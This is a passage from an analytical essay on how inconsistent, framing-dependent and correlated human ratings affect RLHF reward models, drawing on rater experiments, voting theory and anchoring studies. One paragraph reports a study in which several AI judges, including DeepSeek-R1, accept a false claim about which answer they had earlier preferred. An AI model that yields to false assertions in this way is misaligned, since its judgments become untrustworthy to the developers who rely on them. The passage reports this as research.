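A person who fails to notice a swap may still have had a good reason for the original choice, but forgotten the answer's exact wording and trusted the page's account of what happened. The page made this easy by showing one answer alone, without marking it as the first or second of the pair. Some people also had doubts but kept quiet, since nine participants who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

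The reasons people wrote suggest that many of them remembered something of their choice. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons matched the answer the person had chosen, and in 21% they matched the substitute. In another 35.5%, they were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". If people had invented all their reasons from the text in front of them, the reasons should have matched the substitute more often than the original.

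The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices. About a fifth of the time, people gave specific reasons for preferring an answer they had turned down minutes or seconds earlier. A developer who asks raters to explain their choices may therefore collect explanations that have little to do with how they chose. Testing whether the choices were stable would have required giving the same people the same pairs again, which Wu lists among the next steps for research. The swaps came after people had chosen, so they changed no labels, although Wu separately studied how wrong labels affect reward models.

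### Scores that disagree with choices

The gambling experiments compared two ways of asking the same question. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made a similar comparison using answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Annotators scored individual answers from 1 to 7 and compared answers in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether annotators had chosen the answer with the higher score.

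In 500 comparisons, the two formats gave different results about 59% of the time. Most of these mismatches were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner. The disagreement is still substantial, because the formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

Some of the mismatch between scores and choices may have been disagreement between people, because the two seem to have come at least partly from different annotators. It is also unclear whether each format consistently favoured a particular quality. Bansal and colleagues say in their summary that people gave higher scores to denser answers but chose accurate ones in direct comparisons. In an example they discuss at length, however, people chose the denser answer in the comparison but gave it the lower score. The mismatches were concentrated among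 answers that people saw as close in quality, where a small lapse of attention can change which answer wins.

The format in which people judged answers nevertheless affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues used judgments from an AI system to train two reward models, one on scores and the other on choices, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with answers from a stronger model, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people instead scored the answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one.

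*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats by having each person use both. It brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants after about two years. Each person talked with four models side by side, ranked the four conversations from best to worst, and scored each one from 0 to 100.

The model with the highest score was also the one ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% if the two had been unrelated. To compare the full orders, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

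tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The four models form six pairs, and tau between scores and rankings averaged 0.57. Leaving ties aside, scores and rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order and 21% in the opposite order. Each person gave both judgments in one sitting, just after having the conversations, so disagreement between people can't explain the mismatch. Imprecise use of the slider and near-ties could explain some of it. The agreement is much better than guessing would produce, but in about three trials in ten, a person's favourite depended on whether they scored or ranked the models.

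Other ways of asking gave similar results. In 72.3% of cases, the model that participants scored highest was also the one they said they would pay most to subscribe to. Their behaviour was a poor guide to their preferences, since the model a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched a stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. People may write more to a model because they like it, or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

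### Agreement between people

Most datasets contain only one judgment per person for each pair, so developers usually report agreement between people, which tends to be modest. In the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time. Wu's participants matched the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie.

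Figures like these do not reveal how consistent each person is. Take one pair of answers, and let p be the probability that a particular rater picks answer A. Let m be the average of p across all raters. Two raters chosen at random will agree with probability

agreement = m² + (1 − m)².

If a single rater judges the pair twice, with no memory of the first time, the average probability of a match is

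consistency = m² + (1 − m)² + 2 Var(p).

Here Var(p) is the variance of p, which increases as raters differ more from one another. If m is three quarters, agreement is 62.5%, close to the published figures. If every rater picks A three times in four, the variance is zero and consistency is also 62.5%. If three quarters of raters always pick A and the rest never do, consistency is 100%. Agreement of 62.5% is therefore compatible with any consistency from 62.5% to 100%.

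Some disagreement is linked to lasting differences between people. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated people lower ones. But such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits.

High agreement among raters wouldn't show that they have settled values, because people can share a superficial habit. In a follow-up by Kirk and colleagues, the odds that a participant would choose an opening reply rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. People who all tend to choose longer replies will agree with each other and choose consistently, even if none of them would name length as something they want.

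### Where judgments are stable

Raters are steadiest when the answers are easy to tell apart. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, had crowdworkers compare summaries by two models. For each source text, a worker saw five pairs, with new summaries in every pair, and the researchers checked whether he or she favoured the same model throughout. They also measured how distinguishable the two models were on that text:

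separability = the higher of the two models' self-similarity − similarity between the models.

Separability is high when at least one model's summaries of a text resemble each other but not the other model's. Most workers switched which model they preferred at least once when separability was 0.2 or lower, but fewer than half did when it was around 0.4. On one set of news articles where the models wrote similarly, workers picked the same model only 46% of the time. Switching was not always a mistake, since a model can write a good summary and then a bad one. But if a developer collects only one comparison per text, the label depends heavily on which two summaries were compared.

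The harm ratings show a similar pattern. For the harmless question about Goldman Sachs, 89% of people scored the two wordings within 15 points of each other, compared with 63% for the app and 58% for the reactor. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers probably rest on stable preferences. The first premise is therefore most plausible for close comparisons on contested or technical questions. Direct evidence for these cases is still limited, and comes largely from two pairs of prompts and a handful of value-laden replies.

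People's general wishes for AI seem to last much longer than the individual scores they give. In 2023, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave, often asking for factual accuracy and professionalism. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements about two years later, 92% agreed that their statement still reflected what they wanted. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. This is a weak test, because people easily agree with their own words. Nearly half of the participants also edited the text when given the chance, though mostly lightly.

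Those general wishes do not reliably predict particular judgments. In the original study, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people had called important in advance and the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Differences between topics and models may partly explain this, as may trade-offs that people have never had to settle.

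## What collecting more ratings can and cannot correct

Developers who find that raters are inconsistent usually want more of them, and adding raters often helps. The second premise of the argument is that adding raters doesn't correct systematic error, such as when the wording of a question pushes most raters toward the same answer. How much this matters depends on how many errors raters share and how a reward model handles those errors.

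### When averaging works

Suppose two answers give different dates for a treaty, and only one is right. If raters work alone and each picks the right answer 60% of the time, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that whenever voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

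By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater does slightly worse than chance. If the wrong answer sounds more authoritative and each rater picks the right one only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 raters is right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand. The developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the majority is right, because a 55–45 split looks the same either way.

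Even with one rating for each pair of answers, a reward model partly averages out rating errors, because it fits thousands of similar pairs with one set of parameters. If one rater clicks the wrong button, ratings of similar pairs largely offset the error.

Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. The date of a treaty meets this condition. According to the entry, a moral standard that a society constructs for itself could meet it too, if the society constructs it before the vote. A preference that raters form while comparing two answers doesn't meet it. The average will still stabilize as ratings accumulate, but the theorem gives no reason to call the result correct.

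### Errors that raters share

Raters are rarely independent, since they read the same instructions on the same screen and often work for the same vendor. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The average of n ratings then has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. The average is therefore only as precise as one from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. If ρ is 0.2, ten raters give the precision of 3.6 independent ones, a hundred give that of 4.8, and no number gives more than that of five. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

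Replacing people with AI judges can make this problem worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges of the same ability would have been right on about 94%. Across four datasets, the best stable method of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

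Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but these seemingly much better figures leave out the errors that matter most here, which are the mistakes most people share. The human majority defined the right answer, so a shared mistake would have counted as correct.

People can share errors without talking to each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors won't help, because they will all see the same misleading hair. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that, as the jury grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

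If the worse answer would fool even an ideal reader in one comparison out of ten, a very large group of raters who see only the prompt and two answers will be right about 90% of the time. Giving raters more evidence can help where adding raters can't. In a test reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the task and the qualities to look for, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI models.

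If correlated errors favour a different kind of answer in each comparison, some of them will cancel out over a large dataset, but errors that always favour the same kind won't, even if raters are independent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under psychological strain may come to favour emotionally comforting replies. If strain affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting reply in each of them, the overall share choosing that reply rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Correlation between raters makes this shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

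These numbers are hypothetical, and most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people comparing answers. A small shift could still matter because training can magnify it. A rise from 50% to 53% widens the gap between the two scores by 0.12. In an idealized model of training, this multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

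### A preference that changes with the screen

With a constructed preference, a push from the screen can decide which answer wins. Suppose answer A is more accurate and answer B reads more smoothly. A rater who is thinking about accuracy picks A 90% of the time. The same rater, thinking about fluency, picks A only 20% of the time. One screen brings accuracy to mind in 40% of cases, and another, perhaps because it mentions fact-checking, does so in 60%. On the first screen, A's share is

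0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%.

The same calculation for the second screen gives 62%.

| Cases in which the rater thinks of accuracy | Choices of A | Score of A minus score of B | Likely range with 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 47% to 49% |
| 60% | 62% | +0.49 | 61% to 63% |

With 100 ratings from the first screen, the developer couldn't tell 48% from an even split. With 10,000, the developer can be confident that B wins on the first screen and A wins on the second. More ratings would narrow both ranges but wouldn't bring them closer together. A wins on any screen that makes raters think of accuracy more than about 43% of the time, but the developer can't learn from the ratings how often raters should think of it.

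Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, found that screen layout affected how annotators labelled tweets. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when one screen asked about both hate speech and offensive language, and 33.5% when they checked all their tweets for hate speech first and for offensive language afterwards. Each layout produced about 9,000 labels, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

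Carelessness could explain part of the difference, since the single screen took fewer clicks and may have encouraged people to tick one box and move on. Models trained on each of the five sets of labels also made different predictions, but they did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they had not simply learned that layout's quirks.

### What a reward model learns from mixed judgments

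Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as which quality the rater had in mind, who the rater is and which instructions they received. They proved that fitting the usual Bradley–Terry formula to such ratings ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer in the pool.

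This can produce odd results when there are more than two answers. Suppose the example has a third answer, C. In 60% of cases, raters are thinking of accuracy and rank the answers A, B, C. In the other 40%, they are thinking of fluency and rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
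| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, yet the reward model gives B the highest score, which implies that raters would choose B over A about 58% of the time. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks first, the model scores A above B. The model's ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developer included.

A Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. The researchers imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from students whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grants is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but it loses the count by 80% to 20%. Ranking by average value, however, could let a few people with extreme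 preferences outweigh everyone else.

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so real reward models will match a Borda count only roughly. The researchers also proved that the reward model ranks answers by their average value despite hidden context if the context adds random variation that is independent from answer to answer and has the same well-behaved distribution for each. The screen example doesn't meet this condition, because thinking of fluency makes B look better and A look worse at the same time.

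### Wrong labels and close calls

Wu measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Random swaps did little damage to accuracy, the usual measure, which is how often the model gives the preferred answer in a test pair the higher score. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

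Wu sees the steady accuracy as a sign that the usual measure misses the damage. But averaging should also keep accuracy steady, since random swaps make preferences look weaker without reversing most of them. Accuracy did hide some changes. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed which answer it scored higher in 11% of test pairs, and most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The model also relied more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, so random errors in the labels had led to a systematic error in the scores.

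To test whether swapping labels affected the choice of answers, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. Picking with a reward model that was also trained on the original labels raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels and disappeared at 50%, where the labels were no better than coin tosses. Yet even the model trained on these random labels gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only the model's own scores would think that selection was working.

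The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two targeted ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps (clear cases) or those with the smallest (close calls). Swapping the clear cases left the scores largely intact, while swapping the close calls made them nearly useless. The smaller model reversed 23% of its verdicts after the clear cases were swapped and 40% after the close calls were. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls.

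Raters also seem to waver most on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a wavering rater would reverse only some. Wu's experiment is therefore closer to a rating screen that pushes raters toward the wrong choice on close calls than to ordinary inconsistency.

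### Correcting for the question

One response to all this is to use a better model of error. Suppose a developer knows that a share e of the labels are random reversals. The corrected choice rate is then

(observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e).

If e is 10%, the correction changes the first screen's 48% to 47.5% and the second's 62% to 65%. It works for random reversals, but here it widens the gap between the two screens' results from 14 to 17.5 percentage points. Wu likewise argues that noise-correction methods in general can't repair errors that depend on how the question is framed.

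Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of possible scores to each answer. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data is affecting the ratings. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower. Such caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but a developer can't tell from the width of a range whether accuracy should count for more than fluency.

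Randomizing the presentation works well for features that everyone agrees are irrelevant. If raters tend to choose the answer on the left, the developer can put each answer there half the time, and the effect largely cancels out. But if answer A gets 48% of the choices on one screen and 62% on another, using the two screens equally often would give it 55%. That figure is no more neutral than the other two, because it depends on which screens the developer chose to mix.

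Using several screens at least shows which results change from one screen to another. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which is about AI annotators, recommends varying the task's design as well as repeating the task.

A more direct approach is to state what the rater should judge. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues train reward models that take a stated context as input along with the prompt and answers. They prove that the error in a predicted preference is at most the error in predicting it when the context is known plus the error caused by assuming the wrong context.

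Researchers tested how much context helps a reward model predict preferences, using a dataset in which changing the context reverses the preference. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay is better if the reader wants nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if the reader wants the effects on the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, and the researchers deliberately made the choices easy for anyone who knew the context. Without the context, a reward model chose the intended answer 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the context it reached 87%, and a model trained on such examples reached 98.5%. On a second dataset, the corresponding figures were 52%, 68% and 79%.

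Telling raters the context should resolve many disagreements that look like errors but aren't. A child and a physics student need different explanations of why the sky is blue, so raters who picture different readers can disagree and both be right. In the screen example, the company could ask raters separately which answer is more accurate and which is more fluent. Their judgments of each quality might then be much more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how much each should count for a particular user.

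Variation between ratings can also show how strong a preference is. If 75% of raters choose answer A over answer B, a reward model infers a modest score gap, which reasonably represents a weak but real preference. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) treat the share of raters who choose an answer as the strength of the group's preference. They trained a reward model to separate the two answers' scores by an extra margin, which is 1 when the raters are unanimous, 0.5 when they split 75% to 25%, and 0 when they split evenly.

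One study used ten judgments from a language model for each pair because collecting many human ratings would have cost too much. It compared the reward model's predictions with people's estimates of how opinion would divide. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on 106 test examples with several acceptable answers, but barely changed on 44 examples with a single correct answer. These modest gains on a small test suggest that some disagreement is worth keeping in the data.

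Whether 75% reflects a real preference for A depends on whether A still wins on other screens. In the worked example, A would get 75% of the choices on a screen that brought accuracy to mind 79% of the time, but would lose on the screen that did so 40% of the time. If raters thinking of fluency instead chose A 60% of the time, A would win on every screen, with between 60% and 90% of the choices. The developer can't distinguish these two cases using ratings from one screen, however many it collects, but often could with a few hundred from a sufficiently different screen.

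## Whether repeated questions uncover a preference or create one

A developer who wants steadier ratings can put the same questions to the same raters again. The third premise of the argument is that this can make their answers consistent without making them right, so consistent answers may not mean that the raters have worked out what they prefer. Most of the evidence comes from economists, who wanted to know whether the inconsistencies that psychologists had found would persist in markets where people trade the same things many times.

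### Two explanations for answers that settle down

Charles Plott, whose experiments with David Grether had failed to get rid of preference reversals, offered an optimistic explanation in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences, much like Simonson's inherent ones, but may not know them at first. Experience and feedback gradually lead people to act on these preferences, and early inconsistencies are mistakes.

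Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explore the view that many anomalies are errors in how people state their preferences. They also distinguish learning how a procedure works from learning one's own tastes. For example, a rater whose scores become steadier in the second week may only have learned to use a rating slider.

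Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, tested Plott's explanation against their shaping hypothesis, which holds that people adjust their preferences to the cues they meet, such as the prices at which others trade. If so, people's answers would also settle down, but where they settled would depend on the cues.

Raters' answers should become steadier with repeated questions whether the questions uncover a preference or create one. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to compare raters who start from different cues. Suppose a company randomly splits its raters into two groups. One group starts with pairs in which the blunt answer happens to be better written, and the other starts with pairs in which the gentle answer is. If practice helps raters discover preferences they already had, the two groups should become more alike. If the early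 pairs shaped their preferences, each group should become steadier, but the groups should stay apart.

### What people learn from repeated auctions

Early auction experiments seemed to support Plott. People usually demand more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one, and this gap shrinks when they trade repeatedly. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that the type of auction may be partly responsible. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. With ten bidders, that price is well above the typical bid, so bids will rise if people move their bids toward the prices they see. When people are selling, the price is the second-lowest offer, so the same tendency lowers their asking prices, and the gap would narrow even if nobody had discovered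 their preferences.

Knetsch, Tang and Thaler tested a ninth-price auction in 2001, in which buyers paid less than the typical bid and sellers received more than the typical asking price. Over the rounds, bids for coffee mugs fell and asking prices rose, the opposite of what happened in their second-price auctions. This is hard to explain as people discovering what a mug was worth to them.

Markets can still correct some mistakes, an effect Loomes and colleagues call "market discipline". Suppose a seller values a lottery ticket at £5 but asks £7 for it. If the market price is £6, the seller keeps the ticket and misses a £1 gain, which is a reason to ask for less next time. If the price is £8, the seller gets £8 and the mistake costs nothing. Market discipline works only when the price falls between what a person asks and what the ticket is worth to that person.

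Loomes and colleagues found, in an experiment that controlled for shaping, that the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not become less common. Repeated trading may therefore help people discover some preferences, but it doesn't remove inconsistency in general.

Preference reversals disappear when people lose money because of them. In 1990, Chu and Chu took people whose choices and prices conflicted and made them trade bets in a circle, so that they ended up with the bet they started with and less money. People quickly learned to give consistent answers, even about new bets. Later researchers found that this consistency extended to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. But people can avoid the losses by changing either the choice or the price, so they can learn to be consistent without correcting the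 answer that was mistaken. In the grizzly bear experiment, people mainly lowered their prices for long shots, which fits the earlier evidence that those prices were too high.

*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) separated shaping from market discipline more directly. The researchers had 204 students sell lottery tickets in groups of five or seven. Each auction had eight rounds, and the median asking price set the market price. The tickets had no value outside the laboratory, so other people's prices were no guide to what a ticket was worth. In one auction, the researchers used an irrelevant cue to change the price that students expected. In two others, they first gave some students prices so good or so bad that mistakes cost them nothing, then moved them to markets where mistakes were costly again.

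Both kinds of cue had large effects when mistakes were free. Market discipline sometimes weakened these effects but never eliminated them, and in some conditions further trading may have strengthened them. Isoni and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, which are not completely malleable but which irrelevant cues can influence for a long time.

Raters resemble the students who lost nothing by making mistakes, because approving a bad answer has no direct consequences for them. A vendor might tell raters how often they agree with their colleagues, but this feedback would work like a market price by showing them what other people chose. Raters could then raise their agreement rates by copying those choices.

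### Seeing how a choice turns out

Other experiments suggest that repetition does little unless people also see the results of their choices. Someone might choose first between £3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of £4,000, and later between a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000. The second choice is the same as the first with each probability divided by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the person should have the same preference in both. But many people take the certain £3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of £4,000 in the second, which is one form of the Allais paradox.

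*Learning in the Allais Paradox* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2006) found that choices moved toward expected utility theory when people could learn from both thought and experience, but less so when they could only think. By the theory's standard, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In a later experiment with 62 participants, those who immediately saw the outcome of each choice came closer to weighting probabilities in proportion to their size, while those who made repeated choices without seeing the outcomes did not.

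This supports Plott's emphasis on feedback, but a move toward the theory doesn't prove that people had those preferences all along. Watching a long shot lose repeatedly may have taught them what a 20% chance is like.

Raters seldom get this kind of feedback. As a remedy, *RLHS* (2025) explores letting raters see simulated consequences before they judge. It proves that as raters see more steps into the future, their estimates of how much better one course of behaviour is than another approach the true difference exponentially fast. Ordinary RLHF is the case where raters see no future steps.

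The part of the proof that covers choices assumes that a rater already assigns a value to each outcome, using a formula like the one inside a reward model. Under that assumption, hindsight can correct a mistaken forecast. But a rater who learns that a gentle answer let a friend's business fail still has to decide how much honesty was worth compared with kindness, and may have no settled view on that.

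Experience can also leave people with a stable but mistaken ranking, even if Plott is right. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, show this with a mathematical model of a person called Alice, who has a fixed taste for each food but doesn't know it in advance. Let b be her true taste for celeriac and b_t her belief about it at time t. She updates the belief only by eating some, so whenever she doesn't,

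b_(t+1) = b_t.

If she expects to dislike celeriac, she never chooses it, and the belief never changes. She eventually learns her true taste for everything she is willing to try, and her choices settle down. She may still spend the rest of her life avoiding a food she would have loved. (One of the researchers had made this mistake about celeriac.)

A similar problem could arise in online RLHF. If raters reject blunt answers early on, training makes blunt answers rarer, so the raters have fewer chances to find out that they like some of them.

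### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

Some people stay consistent with a starting point unrelated to their tastes. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might commit them to a real purchase.

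Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Their prices were coherent because better products got higher offers, but the general level of the prices was arbitrary.

A second experiment tested whether the effect would fade with experience. It used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. The researchers played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and gave a third group no figure. In each of nine trials, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. If a computer's random price was higher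 than theirs, they heard the noise and received the computer's price.

People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in similar proportions. The gap between their prices didn't narrow over the nine trials, even though they knew what the noise was like and often had to sit through it again. Shaping predicts this pattern. It also shows that experiencing the consequences of their answers doesn't always lead people to correct them.

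Trading in a group didn't remove the influence of the first figure either. When people bid against each other for payment to hear the noise, the bids within each group converged, but they stayed far higher in groups that had started with a figure of $1 than in those that had started with 10 cents. In another experiment, people saw three figures in turn, each with a different noise. Those who saw them in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents asked for 45 cents to hear the last noise, while those who saw them in reverse order asked for 63 cents. The first figure therefore had more influence than the last. If raters behave similarly, the first few examples in their training could matter more than later ones.

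### Consistency from memory

Ariely and colleagues explain these results by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If asked to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, this person could reasonably say yes or no. After saying yes, the person has to value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Someone who remembered every earlier choice and wanted to be consistent would never contradict any of them, even if the first had been nearly arbitrary.

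A rater could do the same with answers. Suppose the rater remembers and repeats a share m of earlier choices, and makes the rest afresh, picking answer A with probability p. Two judgments of the same pair will then match with probability

m + (1 − m)[p² + (1 − p)²].

A rater with no preference between two answers will pick each one half the time. If this rater remembers and repeats 80% of their earlier choices, the two judgments will match 90% of the time. A company that used repeated pairs to select reliable raters might therefore select people with good memories. Waiting longer between the two judgments would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't stop a rater from applying the same rule of thumb both times.

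AI judges can also be consistent because they can reread what they said before. Wu had fifteen language models compare pairs of answers, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, but they could still read their original choice and reasons earlier in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasons and left only the choice, four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to about 52%. Six models still corrected the claim nearly every time.

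In the noise experiments, comparisons were steadier than prices, which is the more encouraging result for developers. In one version, the starting figure changed how much money people wanted to listen to the noise, but not where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. RLHF mostly uses comparisons, but trading clarity against safety is closer to naming a price than to ranking noises by how annoying they are.

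### How well the anchoring results have held up

The influence of an arbitrary starting figure is called anchoring, and later researchers have often found less of it. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and reported that they failed to replicate its result. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who had considered 10 cents. This difference was about half the original and was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

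Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were too imprecise to count as a failure to replicate. In percentage terms, the results were compatible with no effect and also with an effect much larger than the original. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. Simonsohn and colleagues also pointed to successful repetitions of the social security experiment, including one that Simonsohn runs in class every year.

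A non-significant result does not necessarily show that an effect is absent. However, the two studies look less alike when the effect is measured in standard deviations. It was 0.94 in the original and 0.26 in the repetition, where the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.64. This suggests that the original estimate was too high, although the very low prices may explain some of the difference.

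A larger test with wine gave a clearer negative result. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Each person said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by about 2 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to +14 cents.

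In the original experiment, offers for the ordinary wine rose from about $9 in the bottom fifth of social security numbers to $28 in the top fifth. If the digits were evenly spread, offers rose roughly 24 cents for each extra dollar the digits represented. The dice experiment's results were precise enough to make an effect that large unlikely, at least for people selling wine. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that people may already know what wine is worth to them, or that rolling the dice themselves made it obvious that the number was meaningless. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the original experiment also included wine.

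After their participants traded in a market, people in the same group gave more similar prices than before, and the effect was stronger in groups of eight than in pairs. So people can not be swayed by a number from a pair of dice and still move toward what others are willing to accept.

Maniadis also worked on a meta-analysis of 53 anchoring studies, which measured the correlation between the starting figure and the price people gave. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early experiments. It was weaker when people were selling and stronger when the starting figure was not random. Financial incentives made no discernible difference, so paying raters for careful work may not protect them from anchoring.

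The cues that raters get are rarely random. A company that includes a sample rating of 8 out of 10 in its instructions is telling raters something about its standards, and they can reasonably take notice. Such a cue may influence ratings more than a roll of the dice influences the price people put on wine. The company could then mistake the raters' agreement with its own example for independent support.

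### When a choice changes later choices

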